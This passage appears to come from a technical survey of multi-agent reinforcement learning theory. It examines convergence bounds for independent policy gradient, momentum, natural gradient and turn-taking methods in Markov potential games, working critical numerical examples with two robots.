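where R is the largest ratio dₕ*(s)/dₕ(s) over steps and states, and dₕ* gives the visits after player i switches to a best response. The reasoning is the same as in discounted games.

The mismatch coefficient D is the largest such ratio over all pairs of policy profiles. GoodState, one of the paper's test games, has two players with two actions each, and an episode lasts ten steps. One pair of actions leads to the good state with probability 0.9, and every other pair leads there with probability 0.1. The chance of being in either state after the first step is therefore always between 0.1 and 0.9, and D is 9.

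If a door opens only when both robots push, D is infinite because some policies never reach the room behind it. Restarting the robots at random spots does not help, because it guarantees visits to every state only at step 1, and the policy for step 5 improves only through visits at step 5. Forced exploration keeps R finite for the policies in use. If each robot pushes at least 5% of the time, R is at most 20 for one door but can reach 3.2 million for a room behind five doors in a row.

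With exact gradients, the step size is η = 1/(4nAH³), and an ε-Nash equilibrium appears within

T = 32·nSAD²H⁴Φmax/ε²

rounds. The letters have the same meaning as in the discounted bounds. For GoodState with ε = 0.1 and a potential that ranges from 0 to 10, η is 0.0000625 and T is about 207 billion. T should be twice as large, because the proof again takes the greatest distance between two policies to be smaller than it is by a factor of √2.

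### Momentum in place of batches

Without exact gradients, each player uses the REINFORCE estimate from its own episodes, with an exploration floor. Mao and colleagues reduce the noise with a running estimate m, adapted from an optimisation method called STORM. For a player that wants to raise its reward, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Play one episode and use its gradient estimate as the first m.
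2. Set the step size to ηₜ = k/(w + σ²t)^(1/3), where t counts episodes, σ² bounds the noise of one estimate, and k and w are constants. Steps shrink as learning goes on.
3. Move the policy by ηₜ·m and project the result back onto valid policies.
4. Set a weight a = c·ηₜ², where c is another constant.
5. Play one episode with the new policy. From this episode compute g_new with the new policy's action probabilities, and g_old with the previous policy's.
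6. Replace m with g_new + (1 − a)·(m − g_old), and return to step 2.
7. After T episodes, output the policy from an episode chosen uniformly at random.

Step 6 is easier to follow in another form:

m ← a·g_new + (1 − a)·(m + g_new − g_old).

With a = 1, the player uses only its latest estimate. With a small a, it mostly keeps the old m, which combines data from many episodes, and adds g_new − g_old to bring m up to date. g_new and g_old come from the same episode, so their random errors largely cancel if the policy has barely changed.

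Many earlier variance-reduction methods compute an accurate gradient at regular checkpoints, using a large batch of data from one fixed policy. In a game, this works only if all players freeze their policies at the same time, so they must agree on when to do it. The momentum method needs only one episode per update, and every player knows from the reset when the episode is over. *Stochastic Recursive Momentum for Policy Gradient Methods* (Yuan, Lian and colleagues, 2020) had already used momentum to avoid alternating between large and small batches for a single learner, with a bound of order 1/ε³.

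### How much faster is 1/ε^4.5?

According to the main theorem, some episode's policy profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium in expectation after about 1/ε^4.5 episodes. At ε = 0.1 this is about 32,000, compared with a million for the 1/ε⁶ bound of Leonardos and colleagues. Both figures omit the other factors, which are enormous. The appendix of Mao and colleagues gives the number of episodes as

n^(9/4)·D^(9/2)·S³·A^(9/2)·H¹²/ε^(9/2),

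apart from constants and logarithms. For GoodState at ε = 0.1, that is about 5 × 10²³ episodes.

The published exponent of ε does not follow from the paper's own intermediate results either. Its general theorem bounds the average squared slope by roughly (Φmax·L + σ²)/T^(2/3), where L measures how quickly the gradient estimate changes with the policy. The exploration rate is proportional to ε, which makes σ² of order 1/ε and L of order 1/ε^1.5. L is large because the scores contain 1/p for an action with probability p, so a slight change of policy alters them greatly when p is small. Keeping only the σ² term gives the published 1/ε^4.5, but the L term is larger when ε is small. Including it gives 1/ε^5.25, or 1/ε⁵ with the best choice of a constant that the theorem leaves free. Plain REINFORCE steps with the same exploration rate also need about 1/ε⁵ runs, so momentum has no proven advantage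 in the exponent.

Every algorithm needs at least about 1/ε² episodes in some potential games. Mao and colleagues prove this with a game in which all players share one reward but only one player has more than one action. Finding an equilibrium is then ordinary single-agent learning, for which the lower bound was already known. They suspect that the true minimum for independent learners is higher, because in this example the environment doesn't change as other players learn, and the limits on what each player sees don't matter.

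### The old policy's gradient

A more basic problem with the correction g_new − g_old is that g_old is a biased estimate of the gradient at the old joint policy, because it is computed from an episode played under the new one. Each player can compute g_old as the appendix defines it without information from the others. It multiplies its own total reward from the new episode by the scores of its own actions under its old policy.

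In the two-robot example, suppose both robots raise their probability of L from 0.5 to 0.55. Robot 1's gradient for L equals robot 2's probability of L, so it rises by 0.05. In the new episode, both choose L with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. To compute g_old, robot 1 divides its reward of 1 by its old probability, 0.5, so g_old for L averages 0.605 instead of 0.5. g_new averages 0.55, which is correct. The average correction is therefore −0.055, when the true change is +0.05.

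For a single learner, the usual remedy is an importance weight. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) multiplies the old policy's gradient by the episode's probability under the old policy divided by its probability under the new one. The transition probabilities cancel, leaving only the learner's own action probabilities. According to *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient with Second-Order Information* (2022), nearly all variance-reduction methods in reinforcement learning use such weights, although the weights can seriously harm performance.

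In a game, the ratio also contains the other players' old and new action probabilities. Robot 1 can apply its own part of the weight, 0.5/0.55, which brings the average of g_old down to 0.55. Robot 1 lacks robot 2's old and new probabilities, which it would also need to reach the correct value of 0.5. Another single-agent remedy estimates the change in the gradient from second derivatives, but in a game that change also depends on how much the other players changed their policies.

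The appendix proves that the estimate is unbiased for the policy that produced the data. The convergence proof also assumes that it is unbiased for the old policy, which the example contradicts. The error from one small step is small, but the theorem makes *a* proportional to the square of the step size η, so errors of order η stay in the running estimate for about 1/η² episodes. The proof does not show that their sum stays small enough for the bound to hold. The algorithm can therefore run without messages, but its sample bound depends on an unproven step. This gap does not affect the exact-gradient theorem. *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) and Etesami both compare earlier methods but leave out this algorithm, so they do not settle whether the bound holds.

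### What the players still need

Even if the proof were complete, the players would depend on several things that they cannot arrange alone:

- **Resets.** Every episode must start afresh from the same distribution and last exactly H steps, for all players at once.
- **A finite D.** Every state that some policy can reach at a given step must have a positive chance of occurring at that step under all policies.
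- **A common schedule.** All players use the same step sizes, weights and exploration rate, and the formulas for these contain n, D, S, A and H. A player may be unaware of the others while it learns, but whoever sets its schedule must know how many there are. For GoodState at ε = 0.1, the prescribed exploration rate is about one in a million.
- **A way to pick the episode.** The theorem does not identify the good episode, and if the players choose one at random instead, they must all choose the same one.

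### Simulations and the quality of the equilibrium

Mao and colleagues tested the algorithm on three games, with 20 runs each. The first was a one-step team game with three actions per player and three deterministic equilibria, two of which give the maximum reward of 10. After 5,000 rounds, the players' policies were close to best responses and the average reward was about 9. Most runs had reached one of the two best equilibria, and a few had reached the worse one.

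The other two tests were GoodState, with 50,000 episodes, and BoxPushing, a game with about 100 states in which two agents with four actions each push boxes. In one baseline, a central learner controlled both agents. In the other, each agent ran Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that learns action values, as if it were alone. The policy gradient method earned more reward than the separate Q-learners in both games and came close to the central learner in GoodState. The Q-learners settled faster, but on clearly worse behaviour.

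These results are encouraging for independent policy gradient but provide little evidence about the disputed correction. The players used fixed step sizes of 0.0001 or 0.0005 and held a constant at 0.5 or 0.1, so errors in the running estimate faded within a few dozen episodes at most. No run used plain REINFORCE steps, so the experiments don't show whether momentum helped. For the two games with several states, the paper reports rewards but not the Nash gap.

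For some games, theory also limits how bad an equilibrium can be. Let π* be a profile that maximises Φ, and let Vᵢ* be player i's value there. A potential game is (λ, ω)-smooth, with λ ≥ 0 and 0 < ω < 1, if

Vᵢ(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ) ≥ λ·Vᵢ* − ω·Vᵢ(π)

for every player i and profile π. In other words, a player that switches to its part of π* does reasonably well even if the others do not. At an ε-Nash equilibrium, no such switch gains more than ε, which gives

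Vᵢ(π) ≥ (λ·Vᵢ* − ε)/(1 + ω).

With λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.5, each player gets at least 60% of Vᵢ*, minus a small term. This bound holds for every approximate equilibrium, whichever algorithm found it. Mao and colleagues call the outcome nearly optimal, but that is true only if λ/(1 + ω) is close to 1. Congestion games and many auctions are standard examples of smooth one-shot games. The guarantee is trivial for the two robots. If robot 1 plays L and robot 2 plays R, both earn nothing and robot 1 is already playing its part of the best profile, so λ must be zero.

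### Frank–Wolfe steps and Nash regret

Dong and colleagues also reduce noise with a running estimate, but they leave out the correction:

m ← (1 − ρ)·m + ρ·g_new.

The old policy's gradient never appears, so the problem with g_old does not arise. The running estimate is slightly out of date, but the players limit the lag by changing their policies slowly. As in the work of Leonardos and colleagues, their game has at least a fixed probability of stopping at every step, and it restarts after it stops.

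The policy update is a Frank–Wolfe step. In each state, the player finds the action that looks best according to m and moves a fraction η of the probability of every other action to it. For example, if robot 1's policy is (0.5, 0.5), η = 0.1, and L looks better, its new policy is (0.55, 0.45). A mixture of two policies is always a valid policy, so no projection is necessary.

With T episodes, the step size is of order T^(−4/5), the exploration rate is of order T^(−1/5), and m averages over roughly the last T^(3/5) episodes. For T = 100,000, ignoring constants, these are 0.0001, 0.1 and 1,000. During 1,000 episodes the policies move by at most about 0.1, so m is out of date by about that much. A single estimate has a variance of about 10, and averaging 1,000 of them reduces the standard error to 0.1. The errors from delay, noise and exploration are therefore all about the same size, T^(−1/5).

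The Nash regret, here the sum of the Nash gaps over all T episodes, is therefore of order T^(4/5) in expectation. The average gap falls as T^(−1/5), so reaching an average of ε takes about 1/ε⁵ episodes. Ding and colleagues obtained the same exponent with regression. Dong and colleagues argue that the regression result does not cover ordinary tables of states and actions, because a matrix used in the result cannot be inverted. With one feature per state and action, however, the averaged matrix is diagonal and invertible whenever every state-action pair has a positive chance of appearing in the data.

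A bound on Nash regret is stronger than a best-iterate guarantee, which would allow 99,999 of 100,000 episodes to be far from equilibrium. If the gaps in those episodes add up to at most 10,000, no more than a fifth of the episodes can have a gap above 0.5. With ten billion episodes and the same regret rate, the share falls to 2%. An episode chosen at random then probably has a small gap, and the bound also limits how much the players could have gained by deviating during learning. It does not show that the policies converge, because episodes with large gaps may keep occurring, though less and less often.

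The parameters of Dong and colleagues' algorithm depend on the number of players, the size of the largest action set, the minimum stopping probability and T, although Dong and colleagues say that it requires no knowledge of the game. The parameters do not depend on the mismatch coefficient, which is a real improvement, but the regret bound still grows with that coefficient.

They tested the Frank–Wolfe method on the crowding game with eight agents, using 150 updates with ten runs of play per update. Over five random seeds, it reached its final policy much sooner than the projected gradient method of Leonardos and colleagues. The step sizes, 0.1 for Frank–Wolfe and 0.0001 for projected gradient, have different meanings in the two methods, so the difference in speed may partly reflect tuning.

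A second theorem in the paper states that if a player follows the algorithm, its ordinary regret, measured against its best single policy in hindsight, is also of order T^(4/5), whatever its opponents do. The proof outline compares the player's successive policies against the same opponent policies, although arbitrary opponents can change theirs from one episode to the next.

The two robots provide a counterexample. Suppose robot 2 plays L with probability 0.3 in 60% of the episodes and with probability 1 in the rest. It switches between these policies in stretches much longer than the T^(3/5) episodes in robot 1's running estimate, but much shorter than the T^(4/5) episodes that robot 1's policy needs to adjust. In 60% of the episodes, R looks better to robot 1, with an expected payoff of 0.42 against 0.3 for L, so robot 1 ends up playing L with a probability of about 0.4. It earns about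 0.38 per episode, whereas always playing L would earn 0.58. This loss of 0.2 per episode does not shrink as T grows. The Nash-regret bound avoids this problem because it assumes that all players use the algorithm and therefore change their policies slowly.

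## Natural policy gradient and the exact evaluation behind its faster rates

Independent players usually need far fewer rounds with natural policy gradient than with the gradient steps described so far. Under certain conditions, the proven number of rounds falls from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. The proofs again assume, as the 2021 theorems did, that an oracle gives each player exact values before every update. Most of the proofs also contain constants that depend on the path the players take.

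### From a slope to a multiplication

In a softmax policy, the player stores a real number θ(s, a) for each state and action and plays

πᵢ(a | s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ exp(θ(s, b)),

with the sum over its actions b. These probabilities are always positive and add up to one, so no projection is necessary. The slope of the player's value in θ is

∂Vᵢ / ∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · πᵢ(a | s) · Advᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ).

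The advantage Advᵢ averages over the other players' current policies. As under direct parameterisation, the gradient is small in rarely visited states. It is now also small for actions the player rarely takes, however good they are.

Natural policy gradient removes both factors. It measures the length of a step by how much the policy changes, instead of how much θ changes. The Fisher information matrix records how strongly the action probabilities respond to each change in θ, and its block for state s is d(s) times (diag(π) − ππᵀ), where π is the vector of action probabilities. Multiplying the slope by the inverse of this matrix (strictly a pseudo-inverse, because adding the same number to every θ in a state changes nothing) divides each entry by d(s)·πᵢ(a | s). Each θ(s, a) then rises by η·Advᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ), apart from a term that is the same for all actions and cancels in the softmax.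 In terms of probabilities, the update is

πᵢ(a | s) ← πᵢ(a | s) · exp(η·Advᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose both robots choose L with probability 0.99. Robot 1 then earns an average of 0.99 from L and 0.006 from R, a difference of 0.984. With step size 1, the natural update multiplies the odds of L by e^0.984 = 2.68, from 99 to about 265. A plain softmax step raises the θ for L and lowers the θ for R by only x(1 − x)·0.984 = 0.0097 each, so the odds rise from 99 to about 101. The factor x(1 − x) is close to 0 when x is near 0 or 1, so plain softmax is also slow to leave a bad action.

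This can change which equilibrium the robots reach. Suppose robot 1 starts with x = 0.001 and robot 2 with y = 0.99. Under the natural update with step size 1, the robots reach x = 0.43 and y = 0.70 after eight rounds. Both values are above the threshold of 0.375, so the robots continue to (L, L). Under plain softmax, x hardly changes. Robot 2 adapts to robot 1, y drops below the threshold after about 90 rounds, and the pair ends at the worse equilibrium (R, R).

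Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, reach the natural update from another direction. In each state, the player chooses the distribution p that maximises

Σ p(a)·Qᵢ(s, a) − (1/η)·KL(p ‖ πᵢ), where KL(p ‖ πᵢ) = Σ p(a)·log( p(a)/πᵢ(a | s) ).

The first term rewards good actions, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises moving away from the current policy. At the maximum, Qᵢ(s, a) − (1/η)·log(p(a)/πᵢ(a | s)) is the same for every action, so p(a) is proportional to πᵢ(a | s)·exp(η·Qᵢ(s, a)). Advantages give the same result as Qᵢ, because the two differ by the same amount for every action. This is the natural update, with η here corresponding to η/(1 − γ) above. Methods of this form are called mirror descent. Replacing the divergence with half the squared Euclidean distance gives the projected update of Ding and colleagues.

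### Convergence without a rate

Fox and colleagues assume that an oracle gives each player its exact averaged advantages. They prove that the policies in use converge to a Nash equilibrium if all players keep a constant step size below

(1 − γ)³ / (27n²A²M),

where A is the largest number of actions and M the largest visit ratio, as in the 2021 bounds. For two players with two actions each, M = 2 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 0.0000012. Some limit is necessary, because the update can behave chaotically with large steps even in one-shot potential games.

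The proof first shows that the players' separate updates amount to one natural gradient step on the potential Φ. This holds because the players randomise independently, so the joint Fisher matrix splits into one block per player. The proof then bounds the curvature of Φ to show that Φ rises in every round until the policies stop changing.

The proof must still rule out convergence to a profile that is not an equilibrium. The multiplicative update keeps an action at probability zero once it is there, so if robot 1 always chose L and robot 2 always chose R, they would mismatch forever. Fox and colleagues avoid this by starting every action with positive probability. If the policies then converged to a profile that is not an equilibrium, some action whose probability tends to zero would have a positive advantage there. But its probability would grow in every round near the limit, so it could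 not tend to zero.

The theorem gives no rate. Single-agent proofs measure progress against the best achievable value, which is unique. In a potential game, different starting points can lead to equilibria with different values of Φ, as they do for the robots, so Φ may be far below its maximum when learning has almost converged.

The convergence proof applies only when the fixed points of the update are isolated, meaning that none has others arbitrarily close to it, although the paper's title says that the method "always converges". The robot game meets this condition because its only fixed points are three equilibria and two mismatched profiles. The condition fails when a player has two interchangeable best actions, because any mixture of the two is a fixed point.

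In experiments, natural gradient converged faster than projected gradient in almost all ten runs of the eight-agent crowding game. The difference was much larger in a routing game, in which four agents crossed a network of six junctions and earned less on busier links. Projected gradient took about 2,000 iterations and natural gradient about 50. With five or more agents, projected gradient did not converge within 3,000 iterations, while natural gradient took fewer than 100 even with eight. A state in this game lists every agent's position, so there are up to 1,296 states with four agents. The agents rarely visit most of them, which slows projected gradient but not natural gradient. Natural gradient converged with advantages estimated from batches of 20 episodes, although the theorem assumes exact ones.

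### Rates for softmax, and a barrier at the edge

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) gave the first convergence rates for softmax policies in these games. It requires Φ to be the discounted sum of a per-step potential φ(s, a), which is narrower than the definition used so far. We let φ range from 0 to 1 to keep the formulas short.

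Every deterministic profile has zero slope under softmax, including the one where the robots always mismatch, so a small slope does not imply a small Nash gap. The inequality that connects the two contains a new constant, c, which is the smallest total probability that any player puts on its currently best actions in any state in any round. At an equilibrium, every player puts probability 1 on its best actions in every state, while at any other profile with zero slope, some player puts probability 0 on its best actions in some state.

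With B for the largest value of 1/d(s) over policy profiles and states, the bounds are as follows, apart from numerical constants:

| Method | What the oracle returns | Rounds | What is at most ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax gradient | the slope of the player's value in θ | nAB²/((1 − γ)⁴c²ε²) | root mean square gap |
| Natural gradient | averaged advantages | nB/((1 − γ)³cε²) | root mean square gap |
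| Softmax gradient with log barrier | the slope of the player's value in θ | nA²B²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | gap in the best round |
| Natural gradient with log barrier | averaged advantages and d(s) | nAB²/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | average gap |

The first two results again assume isolated fixed points, which Zhang and colleagues use to prove that the policies converge to an equilibrium where each player's total probability on its best actions is 1. Since these totals are positive in every earlier round, c must be positive, but the proof doesn't limit how small it can be. If c is 0.001, it multiplies the natural gradient bound by 1,000 and the softmax gradient bound by a million. For softmax gradient with a single learner, earlier work showed that c can shrink exponentially with the number of states, even from a uniform starting policy.

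The log barrier removes c. Each player adds

λ · Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

to its objective, with the sum over its states and actions. This term falls without limit as any probability approaches zero, so it keeps the policy away from the edges, and the proofs no longer need isolated fixed points. It depends only on the player's own policy, so the players need no messages to compute it. The cost is a bias. With λ = 0.01, the robots near (L, L) settle at x = y = 0.99 and keep a Nash gap of about 0.01. To reach a gap of ε, the players must choose λ of order ε/(AB), so they need to know B.

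The barrier adds a term λ/(d(s)·πᵢ(a | s)) to the natural gradient update, which makes the update depend on state visits again, a dependence the plain natural update had eliminated. This term is very large for rare actions, so Zhang and colleagues had to cap each change at 1 in their experiment to keep the computation stable.

That experiment used a one-state game with a shared reward, in which one player had three actions and the other had two. Both started from uniform policies. At first, the first player's second action looked much better than its third, and natural gradient quickly moved almost all the probability to it. Around iteration 70, the third action became slightly better because the other player had changed its policy, but by then the third action's probability was close to zero. Play stalled between about iterations 100 and 400 with a clearly positive Nash gap. This cannot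 happen in a one-state problem with a single learner, because the ranking of the actions never changes. The versions with a barrier escaped sooner but did not reach an exact equilibrium.

Learning can still be fast when c is small. In the earlier example with x = 0.001 and y = 0.99, c is at most 0.001, yet the natural update brought both robots above the threshold in only eight rounds. The update adds a roughly constant amount to the log-odds each round, so recovery in this example takes time proportional to log(1/c), whereas the bound grows as 1/c.

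### A 1/ε rate and the suboptimality gap

A faster rate is possible when each player's best action is clearly better than its alternatives. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines the suboptimality gap δ as the smallest difference, over players, states and rounds, between the averaged advantages of a player's best and next-best actions. If several actions tie for best, the next-best action is the best one outside the tie. As before, the oracle returns exact averaged advantages.

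In the earlier proofs, a round raises Φ by at least a multiple of the squared Nash gap, which leads to 1/ε² rounds. Sun and colleagues show that a round raises Φ by a multiple of the gap itself, which leads to 1/ε. In a one-state game with step size α, one update earns the players at least a fraction

1 − 1/( c·(exp(αδ) − 1) + 1 )

of what they could gain in total by each best-responding to the others' current policies. For the robots at x = y = 0.5, c is 0.5 and δ is 0.2. With the step size from the theorem, 1/(2√2) = 0.35, the fraction is about 3.5%. At x = y = 0.376, where L earns 0.376 and R earns 0.3744, δ is only 0.0016 and the fraction is about 0.02%.

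For K rounds of a one-state game, the resulting theorem is

average Nash gap ≤ (2/K)·(1 + 2√n/(cδ)).

The bound guarantees an average gap of at most 0.1 after about 590 rounds from x = y = 0.5, and after about 94,000 rounds from x = y = 0.376. Both starts lead to (L, L) in the same game, so the 160-fold difference comes from where the robots begin. The actual average gap from the second start never exceeds 0.1.

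With several states, the bound becomes

average Nash gap ≤ (2B/(K(1 − γ)))·(1 + 2√n/(cδ(1 − γ))).

The players cannot use the bound to decide in advance how long to learn, because c and δ depend on the whole run. They cannot easily check it during the run either, since each player sees only its own advantages. If δ keeps shrinking during learning, the bound no longer gives a 1/ε rate.

Sun and colleagues weaken the condition by requiring only that the suboptimality gap approach a positive limit δ*. Their bound uses δ*/2 and adds a term for the first K′ rounds, after which the gap stays above δ*/2. K′ is not known in advance, so even a million rounds may be too few for the 1/ε rate to apply.

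A near-tie is especially likely when the ranking of a player's actions changes. In the run from x = 0.001 and y = 0.99, robot 2 first prefers R and later L, because x rises past 0.375. With step size 1, x jumps from 0.30 to 0.43 and δ never gets very small. With a much smaller step size, x would land very close to 0.375 in some round, and δ would be almost zero. The small steps that make the potential argument work can therefore make this constant worse.

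A near-tie may also do little harm. Sun and colleagues tested a one-state game with these shared rewards:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 + δ* | 3 |

The row player always prefers row 2, and the column player then prefers column 1 by δ*. Learning was faster with larger δ*, which ranged from 0.001 to 10. But once the row player has settled on row 2, a column player that still mixes between columns can gain at most δ* by switching to column 1. With δ* = 0.001, its policy may take thousands of rounds to settle even though the Nash gap is already below 0.001.

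In another test, three agents with three, four and five actions shared randomly drawn rewards. The suboptimality gap approached a positive constant, c rose towards 1, and natural gradient reached an exact equilibrium, while methods with an entropy term or a log barrier did not. Random rewards rarely produce near-ties, so this test was favourable to natural gradient. Natural gradient was also the fastest method in the crowding game, but Sun and colleagues searched for the best step sizes for the softmax methods and used published ones for the projected methods, which may account for some of the difference.

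### More players, larger steps

Most earlier bounds grow at least in proportion to the number of players n, because simultaneous moves can interfere with one another. Alatur and colleagues reduce this to √n for natural gradient, without needing a suboptimality gap. Their oracle returns each player's exact averaged action values. With φ between 0 and 1, an average Nash gap of ε takes at most

12·D′·√n / ((1 − γ)⁴cε²)

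rounds, where D′ is the mismatch coefficient D for the most favourable starting distribution and is never larger than the number of states.

The improvement comes from a tighter bound on how much the players disturb one another. Suppose 100 players each move one percentage point of probability between two equally likely actions. Adding up these changes bounds the shift in the distribution of joint actions at 100%. But the KL divergence between two joint policies is the sum of the players' own divergences, here about 0.02, and a standard inequality then limits the shift to about 10%. Since this bound grows as √n for n players, they can take steps of order 1/√n instead of 1/n. Sun and colleagues used the same idea a year earlier, and the step sizes in the two papers are identical when expressed in the same units.

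Alatur and colleagues also analyse the version with Euclidean distance, where the bound is

288·D′·ΣAᵢ / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

with ΣAᵢ for the total number of actions across all players. This grows linearly with n but does not contain c. For 100 players with two actions each, the natural gradient bound is the smaller one only if c is above about 0.002.

The number of actions does not appear explicitly in the natural gradient bound, which Alatur and colleagues present as a further advantage, but part of the dependence on it enters through c. If a player starts with a uniform policy over 50 actions and only one is best, c is at most 1/50, so the bound contains a factor of at least 50. Their theorem also assumes isolated fixed points, and the paper's main text reports no experiments.

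In the robot example, starting from x = y = 0.5, the theorem of Alatur and colleagues requires about 3,400 rounds for an average gap of 0.1, while that of Sun and colleagues requires about 590. Starting from x = y = 0.376, they require about 4,500 and 94,000 rounds, respectively. In general, up to constant factors, the 1/ε bound is smaller only if δ is larger than about (1 − γ)ε.

Both √n results rely on the per-step potential φ. Sun and colleagues have a version for the broader definition, but its dependence on n is linear again and its main term has an extra factor of B³A. They leave open whether the two definitions describe the same games.

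### Games without discounting

A factory or a communication network may run indefinitely, and today's output may matter no more than next month's. The natural objective is then the long-run average reward per step. Discounted bounds are of little use in this case because they grow without limit as γ approaches 1. For a single learner, Kumar, Murthy and colleagues (2025) note in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward MDPs* that such bounds grow with the fifth power of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is ten billion at γ = 0.99.

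Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Policy Gradient Methods for Average-Reward Markov Potential Games*, extended the theory to potential games with the average-reward objective. They use differential values instead of ordinary values. A differential value adds up how much the expected reward at each step, from a given starting state, exceeds the long-run average. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and changes state with probability 0.05 at each step. The long-run average is 0.5. Starting from state 1, the expected excess is 0.5 at first, then 0.45, then 0.405, and so on, for a total of 5.

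The sum is finite because the effect of the machine's starting state fades over time. The second-largest eigenvalue of the machine's transition matrix, 0.9 here, determines how quickly it fades, so it plays the same role as γ in a discounted game. Cheng and colleagues place conditions on this eigenvalue and require ergodicity, which roughly means that play keeps returning to every state wherever it starts. Under these conditions, a small change in policy has a limited effect on the differential values, and the average reward is smooth enough for the usual ascent argument.

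Etesami reports that policy gradient, natural policy gradient and a method with a Euclidean penalty all reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within about 1/ε² iterations in this setting. This bound requires an oracle that returns either exact gradients or exact differential action values. Policy gradient also has a guarantee when it learns from sampled play, using about 1/ε⁵ samples.

### What noise does to the proofs

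Fox and colleagues leave estimated advantages to future work. Their proof does not cover that case as it stands, because it requires Φ to rise in every round. Their conclusion can also fail when advantages are estimated. For example, suppose a single robot always earns 1 from action L and 0.6 from action R. With exact advantages, the natural update leads it to L from any starting policy that gives both actions positive probability. Suppose instead that the robot starts at 50–50 with step size 1 and estimates each action's value from one trial per round. The estimate is the reward divided by the action's probability if the robot took that action, and zero otherwise.

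If the first trial is R, the estimate for R is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the probability of R rises to 0.77. A second R raises it to 0.88, and a third to 0.93. L becomes rare so quickly that the robot has about a 29% chance of never trying it. In those runs the robot converges to the worse action, even though the estimates are unbiased. Larger batches make this less likely but don't rule it out.

In those runs, c is zero. The unregularised theorems of Zhang and colleagues, the 1/ε theorem of Sun and colleagues, and the √n theorem of Alatur and colleagues all divide by c, and their proofs show that c is positive only by using the convergence of exact updates to an equilibrium. Extending any of these proofs to noisy estimates would therefore require a new argument. In the setting of Sun and colleagues, errors larger than δ can also hide which action is best. Alatur and colleagues note the problem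 with c. They expect their Euclidean version, whose bound does not contain c, to extend easily to estimated values, but they do not prove it.

Softmax gradient with a log barrier is also a good candidate. Its proof uses the standard analysis of gradient ascent on a smooth function, and its REINFORCE estimates don't contain the factor 1/p that makes estimates for rare actions so noisy under direct parameterisation. Standard results for noisy gradient ascent should therefore apply, but Zhang and colleagues prove only the exact case. Natural policy gradient with a log barrier is harder because the player would also have to estimate 1/d(s).

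For average rewards, the 1/ε⁵ result shows that the policy gradient argument can be adapted to noise, but the natural gradient rate still depends on the oracle. Etesami later proved a guarantee for discounted games in which players learn from single payoff samples and use a KL-projected form of the natural update.

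## What turn-taking, messages and shared signals add

When all players learn at once, learning requires extra samples or extra assumptions. Coordination can reduce these requirements. The reduction is easiest to measure in games where one method uses turns or messages and another uses neither.

### One learner at a time

While only one player learns, its averaged single-agent problem stays fixed and its old data remain valid. In Nash-CA, the turn-taking algorithm of Song and colleagues for episodic potential games, all players start with deterministic policies and repeat the following round:

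1. They play the current profile for about H²/ε² episodes, and each player averages its total reward.
2. Player 1 learns for about H³SA₁/ε² episodes while the others keep their policies fixed. It tests its new policy for another H²/ε² episodes, notes the estimated gain and returns to its old policy. Then player 2 does the same, and so on.
3. If the largest estimated gain is above ε/2, the player with that gain adopts its new policy. Otherwise, learning stops.

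The estimates are accurate enough that each switch raises the switching player's value by at least ε/4 with high probability. Φ rises by the same amount, so there can be at most 4Φmax/ε switches. For small ε, the total number of episodes is of order

Φmax·H³·S·ΣAᵢ / ε³,

apart from logarithms. For the GoodState game at ε = 0.1, this is about 80 million, compared with about 5 × 10²³ for the message-free method of Mao and colleagues.

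The bound does not contain the mismatch coefficient D, because the single-agent method explores states and actions it has rarely tried. Suppose a door opens only when both robots push, and robot 2 never pushes. Then D is infinite, and robot 1 will never see the room behind the door. But it doesn't need to, since neither robot could get there by changing only its own policy. The single-agent method estimates transition probabilities, so Nash-CA is not model-free.

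Turn-taking also lets the players know when to stop, which a best-iterate guarantee does not. In the last round, they check the most each player could gain by changing only their own policy, so the final profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability.

But it doesn't solve the problem of bad equilibria. If the two robots start at (L, R), robot 1 could gain 0.6 by switching to R and robot 2 could gain 1 by switching to L. Robot 2 has the larger gain, so they end at (L, L). If they start at (R, R), neither can gain by switching alone, so learning stops immediately and each gets 0.6.

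Nash-CA needs messages to compare the players' gains, but its bound does not depend on choosing the largest gain, because any switch with an estimated gain above ε/2 raises Φ by at least ε/4. The players could therefore take turns on a fixed timetable, each deciding alone whether to switch. They would need a common clock and a way to learn that a full cycle had passed without a switch.

### Keeping a joint limit without turns

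In many applications, the players must also keep their combined behaviour within a limit, such as a cap on average delay in a network. In a constrained potential game, V_c(π), the expected total of a cost that all players incur together, must not exceed a given limit. The players are at a constrained Nash equilibrium if they stay within the limit and none of them can gain by switching alone to another policy that also keeps them within it.

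Such a limit can create new equilibria. Suppose the passage on the left is narrow, so the two robots incur a cost of 1 whenever both choose L. The average cost may be at most 0.25, so xy ≤ 0.25. (R, R) is still an equilibrium, worth 0.6 to each robot, but x = y = 0.5 is now an equilibrium too, worth only 0.4. Each robot would do better by choosing L more often, but that would break the limit.

A single learner can handle a limit by paying a price λ for each unit of cost and adjusting λ until the limit holds. With several players, this can fail. For the robots, the goal becomes

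v(x, y) − λ(xy − 0.25).

At λ = 0.4, the highest possible value is 0.7, reached at both (L, L) and (R, R), and every other λ gives a higher maximum. With a shared coin, the robots could earn 0.7 and just meet the limit by choosing L together a quarter of the time and R together otherwise. Robots that randomise independently cannot do this and can earn at most 0.6 within the limit, so the shared coin would add 0.1.

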